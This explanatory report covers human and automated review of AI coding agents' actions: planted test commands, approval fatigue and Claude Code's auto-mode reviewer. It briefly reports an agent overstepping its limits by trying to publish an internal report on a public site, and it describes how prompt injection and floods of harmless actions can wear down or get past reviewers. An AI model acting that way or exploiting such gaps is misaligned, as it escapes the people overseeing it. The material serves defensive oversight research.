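In this experiment, the testers caught few of the dangerous commands that automated review missed. Adding their refusals to the automated ones would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that automated review blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands the model missed were also harder for people. This result doesn't predict how people would do if they saw only the few requests a model was unsure about, because they would have fewer prompts to answer and a reason to look closely.

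Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated block rate stayed level. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, but the late group may also have contained more careless people from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show the planted prompt, and if the sessions were of similar length, the testers who clicked fastest would have reached their fiftieth prompt soonest.

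Some of the 143 refusals may have had nothing to do with the danger. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's prompts for all sorts of reasons. If the testers did the same, that could account for about 30 of the refusals, and the 5% refusal rate late in a session would be barely above the usual rate. Anthropic hasn't published how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so outsiders can't check this.

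The same gap affects the comparison with automated review, since a model that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. The automated reviewer probably isn't blocking indiscriminately, because Anthropic has reported that automated review wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure, which comes from other data.

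The setting could have pushed the testers' result in either direction. Their own projects weren't at risk, and someone who believes an environment is disposable may reasonably let an agent delete everything in it. A developer at work has more to lose and knows better which commands belong in her project. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and developers in its chart, and it doesn't list the commands, so it is hard to judge how obvious the danger was to them.

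The company that sells the automated reviewer produced these results, so an independent repetition would be valuable. Still, even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would approve almost 60% of them. That is a strong reason not to rely on people who answer routine prompts all day, but much weaker evidence about a specialist who reviews three serious requests a day and has the relevant facts.

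Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show how careful any individual was. The 13.6% rate could mean that every tester had roughly a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or that one tester in seven read everything and the others read nothing. If all reviewers are equally likely to notice, a company would have to change the prompts or the workload to raise the rate. If only a minority read carefully, it could give them the serious approvals.

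### Fictional weapons in airport luggage

Airports have planted cases on a much larger scale. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was introducing Threat Image Projection, software that adds pictures of guns and other weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the security officer responds. The FAA also planned to check whether the pictures were a fair test by comparing officers' performance on real and fictional threats, counting false alarms as well as hits and misses (Monichetti and Snyder, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, 2000).

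Much better evidence came later from a European airport. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 officers saw over four years. The system was set to add a fictional threat to 2.9% of bags. An officer who suspected something pressed a button and learned immediately whether the threat was fictional. If it was, she had to examine the same bag again without the added image; otherwise, staff inspected the bag further.

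The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items. Officers who scored higher on the planted images were more likely to find these items, with the odds rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in score. But the officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Scores on planted tests can therefore help compare people or track changes over time, but they can overstate how many real dangers people would catch.

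The planted images may have been easier to spot partly because some looked fake. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which officers found about a third of such images unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images could undermine the system. Scores at the European airport rose over the four years. The officers may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year. Reviewers at a company would soon learn to recognise planted commands if they were always aimed at the same invented server.

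Immediate feedback can mislead too. When an officer learns that the item she flagged was not a planted image, she may assume the bag is safe even if it contains a real weapon. This is one reason Buser and colleagues want airports to keep doing covert tests.

Like Anthropic, they had no usable false-alarm rate, because the system stored only the total number of rejected bags, and officers had rejected many of those for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids.

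Planted images have also shown that screeners miss more prohibited items later in a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which the detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was 2%, and the rate then fell faster as the shift went on.

### Why rare dangers are easier to miss

Dangerous commands are rare, like dangerous bags in luggage screening. In an experiment with simulated luggage, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites these figures and lists similar results for road hazards and medical images.

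To explain this, psychologists separate a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell dangerous items from safe ones, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she calls something dangerous. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the detection rate, F is the share of safe items she refuses by mistake, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one reviewer refuses 60% of dangerous requests and 2% of safe ones, while another refuses 75% and 5%. Both have a d′ of about 2.3. The second reviewer catches more because she is readier to refuse, and in 1,000 requests with 10 dangerous ones she would also wrongly refuse about 30 more safe requests than the first.

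Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Smaller studies tended to find larger increases in reluctance, so the average increase may be exaggerated.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, they attributed most of the effect of rarity to mind wandering. The evidence depends on people's own reports, and the "rare" targets appeared in 10% of trials, presumably far more often than dangerous commands do. The right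 remedy depends on which explanation is correct, because a reviewer who has become reluctant to refuse may benefit from more planted cases, while one whose mind wanders may need a break.

Planted cases can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a target. They found more of these targets when the researchers added 50 displays, scattered among the others or in one block, and told them after each added display whether it had contained a target. The students raised few false alarms either way. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the improvement for each kind depended on how often the added displays contained that kind. If the same holds for approval prompts, planting deletions would do little to make a developer better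 at spotting data leaks.

Planted actions may also help largely by making reviewers more willing to refuse. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared two ways of searching simulated scans. Either two people read every image, or one person read them after the researchers had added so many planted targets that 44% of the images contained one. When the targets were fuzzy shapes standing in for tumours, the single readers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers saw no convincing gain in sensitivity.

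These experiments used pictures, whereas a permission prompt has to be read and understood, so the percentages don't apply to prompts, though the direction of the effect probably does. If so, testing reviewers with planted dangerous actions also changes the result, because a reviewer who regularly sees them is likely to refuse more often than one who never does.

### How to run a test

A company should base its planted actions on real incidents and near misses. Reviewers must be able to recognise the danger from what they can see or open; otherwise the test measures the approval prompt rather than the reviewer. Scores also depend on how visible the danger is. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* often missed silent defects but readily identified faulty code when a check visibly failed, so a company should plant both obvious and subtle cases and report the results separately.

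Each planted case needs a safe counterpart that looks similar, to reveal reviewers who refuse anything unusual:

| Reviewer | Planted case | Safe counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | delete a shared branch that holds unmerged work | delete a shared branch whose changes are all in the main code |
| Developer | upload a file of invented customer records to a public site | upload a published manual to the same site |
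| Supervisor | a delivery update that includes another (invented) customer's address | the same update with the right address |

Someone who didn't write the test cases should check them before reviewers see them. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an expert spent about five minutes inspecting each of 12 pairs of sound and defective software packages before AI auditors judged them.

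Including safe actions in the test shows how often reviewers reject sound work. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers of scientific code on 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. The pipeline's checks stopped 64 of the defects. But a comparison of eight reviewing models also produced 113 false rejections, all on the grounds that the tests were inadequate. The researchers also checked the reasons given for 308 rejections that seemed correct and found that 295 named the actual defect. A company can do the same with people by asking for a short reason after a refusal. Otherwise, someone who refuses one request in ten at random will appear to detect 10% of the dangers.

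If automated review comes before human review, a dangerous action planted directly on the reviewer's screen tests only the reviewer, while one planted in the agent's activity tests both stages together. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the second kind of test for AI companies, counting the seeded flaws that neither AI monitors nor people identify. It reports that less than 0.01% of agent activity at these companies reaches dedicated human safety review, so a good score for the human reviewers alone would reveal little about the rest. A company needs both tests to know which stage failed.

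Anthropic's method is the simplest way to make a case harmless. It changes only the displayed text, so answering "Yes" sends no command. The reviewer then has to see the real request, just as the airport officer has to look at the bag again.

There is no established frequency for planted cases in agent approvals. Airports typically plant threats in 1% to 4% of bags. At 1%, a developer who answers 60 prompts a day would see about three planted cases a week. The software should place them at random so that the developer can't guess when the next one is due. Random placement also allows a fairer comparison of early and late prompts than Anthropic's published account does.

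Reviewers can know that some requests are planted, as long as they don't know which ones. The airport officers knew they were being tested this way. If the programme is permanent, any extra care it causes is part of how reviewers normally work. But a test announced for a single week in March will probably make them look more careful than they are the rest of the year.

A refusal counts as a detection, and so does an edit that removes the danger, such as taking an unmerged branch off a deletion list before approving it. A question also counts if the reviewer withholds approval until she gets an answer. The company should report the false-alarm rate on the safe counterparts alongside the detection rate, because improving either one can worsen the other.

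After each planted case, the software should tell the reviewer that it was a test and point out the detail that showed the danger. It shouldn't tell her she was right every time she approves a safe request. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a larger effect when people got feedback after every trial, probably because the feedback keeps reminding them that nearly everything is safe. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that finding an invented citation in an AI's answer had "snapped me out of it". How long the renewed attention lasts is unknown.

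Planted cases include only the dangers their designers thought of, so records of real defects are a useful complement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies record each defect in AI-generated work, how serious it was, whether a person had reviewed the work, and whether the defect was found during the review or later. Defects that reviewers missed can also be used to design new planted cases.

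### How many cases a verdict needs

If a reviewer's true detection rate is d and the planted cases are independent, her chance of refusing all n of them is dⁿ. Suppose she refuses 20 out of 20. A reviewer with a detection rate of 86% would do that about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05, and a worse reviewer would do it less often. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that her detection rate is above about 86%.

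| Planted cases, all refused | Detection rate is above (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single miss, or 19 refusals out of 20, lowers the lower bound on the true refusal rate considerably, to about 78%. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* uses a slightly different calculation that gives both ends of the range. It reports 75.8% to 100% for 12 defects found out of 12, and 55.2% to 95.3% for 10 out of 12. With so few cases, the ranges overlap, so the same ability could produce either score.

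If one prompt in every hundred is a planted case, the developer who gets 60 prompts a day would need about 33 working days to see 20 planted cases. A supervisor who decides five serious requests a day would need more than a year, and both the work and the supervisor may have changed by then.

Ranking people takes even more cases. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences in skill. To reach 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, each officer had to see 93 to 189 planted images in half a year, depending on the period. They recommend at least 0.8 if the result has consequences for the officer, and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 would have taken 357 to 728 images, and in the final half-year nobody saw that many. The number of images needed grew as scores improved, because people who all do well are hard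 to tell apart.

Few people who approve agent actions will see hundreds of planted cases, so most companies can only judge reviewers as a group. If 40 reviewers get five cases each and refuse 150 of the 200, the group's detection rate is 75%, with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 81%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because one person's five answers tend to be similar. The estimate is still precise enough to compare two versions of a prompt if one works much better, and to show whether reviewers are approving most dangerous requests.

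### Consent, trust and accidents

Anthropic's testers had agreed to take part in a study. Employees who approve an agent's actions usually haven't, and they can't easily refuse their employer. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted images because deceiving professional radiologists would not be possible in a real clinic. A company should likewise tell reviewers beforehand that it plants cases, what it records and who sees individual results. Secret tests might give a more natural first result, but reviewers talk to each other, and one who learns about the tests from a colleague has good reason to distrust both the next prompt and the company.

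European airports must give officers extra training if their scores fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise people for their scores. With only five planted cases per person, penalties would depend largely on chance. A reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous actions on average has a 67% chance of missing at least one of the five. Fear of missing a case would also encourage reviewers to refuse anything unfamiliar, which slows the work and may lead their colleagues to look for ways to bypass them. After a miss, the company should first ask what the reviewer's screen displayed and how many requests were waiting.

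Reviewers may also start to dismiss real dangers as tests. They must be told to refuse and report a dangerous request even if they think it was planted. Nobody should be made to feel embarrassed for raising the alarm over a planted case. Someone on duty must be able to confirm quickly that a case was planted, before a worried colleague shuts down a live system.

The worst outcome is that a planted action runs. This can happen if the test sends a working command and relies on a filter to block it after approval, because the filter may fail. Changing only the command displayed in the approval prompt avoids this, but other risks remain. A curious developer may copy the command into her own terminal to see what it does, so it should name only files and servers that don't exist. If the prompt offers "don't ask again", choosing it could save a real rule, so the test has to disable that option or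 delete the rule immediately. A comment attached to a refusal could also reach the agent, which never proposed the action and might change its work in response.

Tests of the whole process carry more risk, especially if testers hide hostile instructions in a document to see whether the agent follows them and whether anyone stops it. The agent may follow them in a way the testers didn't foresee. Such tests belong in an isolated copy of the system with invented data and no working passwords.

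The approval record also needs to label planted cases, with the label hidden from reviewers until they have answered. Without it, an auditor could later count a refused test as a real danger averted, or waste time looking for a branch that never existed.

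## Limiting the number of approvals and using automated review

If reviewers approve most of the dangerous actions that a company plants among their prompts as a test, it usually makes more sense to ask people about fewer actions and let software decide the rest. Reminding reviewers to read carefully doesn't give them more time to read, and requiring a second approval adds to the number of prompts.

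### Why people stop reading prompts

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps recurring without consequences. Psychologists call this habituation, and research that Salerno and colleagues cite has found it when people see computer security warnings. Permission prompts seem likely to cause it too, because they look much the same each time and usually nothing bad follows a "Yes".

Habituation and tiredness both contribute to approval fatigue, but they may need different remedies. A break should help a developer who is tired. But if she has learned from hundreds of harmless prompts that reading them is a waste of time, she may still approve them unread after a week's holiday. To change that, the company would have to show her fewer prompts, with a larger share that deserve careful review.

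Dangerous requests also tend to come while a person is approving routine ones. Mitchell and colleagues explain that people make routine decisions quickly, using rules of thumb, and don't easily switch to slower reasoning in the middle of a task. A developer who has just approved thirty test runs has to make that switch when the next request is to delete a shared branch.

Practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave several reasons for not reading approval requests. One, who did check every request by hand, said, "This really is exhausting." Another felt that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third, describing a deadline three hours away, said, "I'm not going to read anything." Fewer prompts would help the first two, but the third also needs a manager who allows time for review.

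In the same researchers' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skip or cut short reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Although 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, fewer than half said they read the requests carefully, so some of those who report paying close attention apparently don't read carefully.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

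If reviewers get worse with every request, sending them more requests could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulated reviewer whose reliability r, the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many requests she has already handled:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action among her first 25 requests. After that, her chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each request, reaching 50% after 50 requests and its floor of 20% after 65.

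Turan combined this reviewer with a model that scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk. Actions that scored below a threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if the model scored it too low or the reviewer was worn out. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run automatically, but it gives the reviewer more to check, so more get through because of fatigue.

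| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to her at the safest setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through when she gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When a reviewer with a capacity of 25 was sent 64% of the actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when she had to review them all. When she reviewed them all, her reliability was at its lowest for about the last 60 actions.

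Turan assumed that the simulated reviewer becomes less reliable with each request but did not measure this fatigue in people, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers tire this way. The result depends on that assumption. If reliability stayed constant, sending the reviewer another action could never do harm, because an action that runs automatically has no chance of being stopped. When reliability falls with each request, every harmless action reviewed early in the day makes the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one later.

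The 64% figure is also not a setting to copy, because Turan chose mostly difficult cases and labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, a far higher share than most developers would see. Other people might have labelled the actions differently. When a language model judged them in three roles, it rated 87 safe as a pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as a cautious one. The simulated reviewer also makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most planted commands even early in a session.

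Raising a reviewer's capacity can matter as much as choosing which requests to send her, which seems useful to know even if the numbers are wrong. In the simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 who received every request let through slightly less danger than one with a capacity of 25 at the safest setting. A company might raise capacity with clearer prompts, breaks or a second person to share the work. The formula has no term for rest, so it can't predict how much a break would help.

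Attackers could also wear the reviewer out by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. Turan simulated this too. With a policy that sent the reviewer 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless ones gave the attack a 40% chance of success. With a policy that sent 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100. This comparison assumes that the malicious action still reaches the reviewer, but a policy that sends fewer actions for review may let it run automatically.

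### Capping one person's reviews

US federal rules already limit how many slides one person may review in cytology, the study of cells for signs of disease. A laboratory worker may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes for each. The limit covers all the laboratories where she works. Someone who works only four hours on slides may examine at most 50.

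The rules also forbid laboratories from using the 100-slide limit as a performance target. A supervisor must set a limit for each worker based on that worker's performance and reassess it at least every six months. A company could do the same for people who approve agents' actions, because a single limit for everyone would be too high for some and would soon become a quota.

Automation raised the limit on how many cytology slides a person may screen in a day, but didn't remove it. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the US Food and Drug Administration set a maximum of 200 slides a day for the first semi-automated screening device, which it approved in 2003, and 170 for another that followed five years later. The limit of 200 includes slides reviewed by hand. Slides are much more alike than an agent's actions, so these numbers don't apply to permission prompts,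 but they suggest that people need a limit even when a machine helps them review.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. It suggests tracking how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour, how often they override the agent and how many planted errors they catch. The share of planted errors caught is the best guide to where to set the limit. If reviewers catch most planted errors in their first fifteen requests of the day but few after thirty, the limit should be between fifteen and thirty.

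The company must also decide what happens to new requests after a reviewer reaches her limit. If they are approved automatically, the actions skip review, and a dangerous one can get through most easily on a busy day. Reid and colleagues suggest slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. Each option takes time or money, which is one reason to remove unnecessary requests first.

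### Removing questions without a model

Ordinary settings can remove many approval prompts. For example, they can block actions that nobody would approve, so the agent doesn't have to ask about them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use their settings to block recursive deletes, which delete a folder and everything inside it.

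Many people already have such limits in mind. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never give one full administrator rights. An administrator may have to turn these limits into settings, since people in Yan's experiment rarely chose "never" when they wrote their own rules. Taking away the agent's access works even better, because no one has to refuse a request to delete the live database if the agent's account can't reach it.

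Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement, such as whether a delivery update has the right order number. They also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing a person all the changes together. The person can then understand and review the work as a whole instead of answering a series of small prompts. This works only if the person can still undo everything the agent has done in the meantime.

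After these measures, some actions will still be too varied for a fixed rule to cover and too numerous for a person to review. Automated review is meant for these.

### How automated review works in Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code applies its fixed rules first. It lets the agent read files, search the code and edit files inside the project without further checks, because developers can inspect and reverse those edits. It also follows narrow rules the user has saved, but sets aside very broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command.

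Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, go to a separate model for review. Anthropic gives this model the user's messages and the agent's actions, but removes the agent's explanations and the contents of files and web pages it has read. A false claim by the agent that "the user already approved this" therefore can't influence the decision, and neither can instructions hidden in a web page. But the reviewing model also lacks some useful information. If the agent wants to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the model can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

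The model checks the action against more than twenty rules on matters such as destroying data, sending it outside the company and weakening security. It then checks for exceptions and for the user's permission. In one case Anthropic describes, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Automated review blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

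Each action gets a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If this check blocks the action, the model considers it again and reasons through the decision before giving a final answer. Anthropic published the results of both steps in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
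| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes nearly all the false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the quick check had blocked. Anthropic might accept this because fewer false alarms mean fewer returns to manual prompts. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts, or stops if it is running from a script with nobody to ask. False alarms would use up the twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the quick check alone, compared with about 5,000 with both steps.

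A company that builds a reviewer for a more dangerous system might prefer the extra interruptions. But dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer with Claude Code's error rates would raise about four false alarms for every dangerous action. A person who had to check every blocked action would mostly see false alarms, and could get as used to them as to ordinary prompts.

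### How good the evidence is

The 17% figure comes from 52 actions, of which about nine got through, giving a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test can't show how the model handles overreach that nobody notices. The harmless actions also all came from Anthropic employees, and the model may block more harmless actions when other people use it for different work.

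Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

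The difference may have causes other than the quality of review. Users chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a business software company, who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more actions that could cause serious harm, even if those users review carefully.

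How Anthropic selected the sessions could also distort the comparison. If its safety systems flag sessions in which auto mode blocked a dangerous action, those sessions increase the auto mode total without adding harm, which lowers auto mode's rate of harm. Anthropic doesn't say whether this happened or how many sessions it compared. The figures are consistent with automated review preventing harm, but they don't show that switching modes would cut a company's serious incidents by more than half.

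Tests with deliberate attacks avoid the problem of users choosing their mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve its reviewer. The share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

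Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether instructions hidden in outside content could make agents do something harmful, such as leak data. Each agent faced 720 attempts. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model in Codex with Auto-review, Codex's version of automated review.

The test provides better evidence that automated review helps in Codex than in Claude Code, although the overall comparison favours Anthropic. When Claude Code skipped permission checks altogether, only 0.09% of the attempts succeeded against Claude models, so its reviewer had almost nothing to catch. Against the OpenAI model, 19.03% of the attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

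Neither these tests nor the planted-command experiment compared automated review with a careful specialist who has a few serious requests and enough time to review them. Anthropic itself calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every action carefully.

### How far it has spread

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It had already made this change in Claude Code. As a result, a model will check an agent's actions for many people who have never written code.

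Codex offers Auto-review as one of several modes. Michael and Roesner found in their comparison that commercial agents often leave users to choose between answering many manual prompts and letting a model decide. Companies can also build their own systems. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, wrote a program that sent each proposed action to a small model. According to Vorwerck, it approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person through the company's chat system.

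When automated review is on by default, a developer's use of it doesn't show that she consented to it. She may never have opened the settings, and may not know that a model is approving commands for her. Administrators can fix the mode for a whole organisation or switch auto mode off, and whoever makes that decision should record it in writing with their name and reasons. Otherwise, the company may find after an accident that nobody there decided to rely on automated review.

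### What critics object to

Mitchell and colleagues argue that as people hand more work to machines, they lose the skills they need to supervise them. They draw on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when the machine fails. Auto mode could fit this description well. After three blocked actions in a row, it returns control to a developer who may not have followed the session for hours and must judge a case that the agent couldn't resolve.

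Supporters can reply that answering sixty prompts by reflex doesn't maintain any skill worth having. Some evidence also suggests that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, experienced users approved more actions automatically than others, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned where their attention was useful. The data can't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, though, and new users who begin with automated review may never gain the same experience.

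The critics accept some automation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that need no judgement. Claude Code's reviewer, however, has to judge, for example, whether an instruction to "clean up old branches" includes the copies on the server. Anthropic found that it made most of its mistakes on questions like this. A company can reasonably accept such mistakes when the damage is small and easy to reverse, and require a person to review the action when it isn't.

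Companies can also help people stay in practice. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people even where software could make them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, breaks, and rotation between tasks. They also warn that people tend to agree with an AI's judgement if they see it before forming their own. So if a model has already checked a serious request, the approval screen should not display "passed" until the person has answered.

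Responsibility is harder to settle. Reid and colleagues point out that an AI system can't face sanctions or answer for what it does. If the reviewing model lets an agent delete a colleague's work, the company could blame the developer who started the session, the administrator who chose the mode or the supplier of the model. One of the engineers in Vorwerck's article says the developer is responsible: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." Holding him responsible is fair if he chose auto mode and knew its limits, but less so if his employer imposed it and gave him no way to watch the agent.

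Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility to particular roles before anything goes wrong. For instance, the developer could be responsible for her instructions, and a named manager for deciding which actions run without human approval. This leaves some disputes open, particularly with the supplier, but it is more honest than having the developer approve sixty actions just to put her name in the log.

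An automated reviewer trained on past human approvals will also learn to allow whatever tired reviewers allowed. It is safer to train and test it on decisions that a second person has carefully redone and on planted cases with known answers.

### Sorting actions

The company still has to decide which actions a person must review. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and some of its customers also have people review messages to others. An engineering manager at Garner Health told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. Reid and colleagues would let software handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to affect outsiders.

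These recommendations fit into a rule that considers whether the company can undo an action, whom it reaches and whether the decision needs human judgement:

1. Forbid the action if nobody would have a good reason to approve it.
2. Send it to a person if it could seriously harm someone and can't be fully undone, or if the decision depends on something software can't properly weigh, such as fairness to a job applicant.
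3. Let it run without a check if it is easy to undo and affects only the user's own work.
4. Give everything else to automated review, and have a person check the results or a random sample.

| Action | Can it be undone? | Whom does it reach? | Does it need human judgement? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | yes | the developer | no | nobody at the time; she reviews the finished change |
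| Push to the agent's own working branch | yes | colleagues can see it, but their work stays the same | rarely | automated review |
| Send a standard delivery update | no | one customer, with little risk of harm | only the wording | software checks each one; a person approves the wording and a sample |
| Delete shared branches | only if a copy exists | colleagues | yes, about who still needs them | a person |
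| Reject a job applicant | sometimes, but often too late | the applicant | yes | a person |
| Publish customers' records | no | customers | no | nobody; the software forbids it |

If nobody can tell what a command will do, the company should treat it as irreversible or run it in isolation first. But reversibility alone is a poor test of whether an action needs approval. Nobody can recall an email such as the delivery update, but a person who had to approve every routine email would soon stop reading them.

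Suppose the developer who gets 60 prompts a day sorts them by this rule. Forty are edits and test runs, which can go ahead in an isolated copy of the project, and 17 go to automated review. The remaining three are a change to the live shop, the deletion of some shared branches and a message to a client. People in the ledger study took about 16 seconds on a conventional prompt, so all 60 would take her 16 minutes at that pace. In about the same time, she can spend five minutes on each of the three, long enough to open the list of branches and ask a colleague whether he still needs his.
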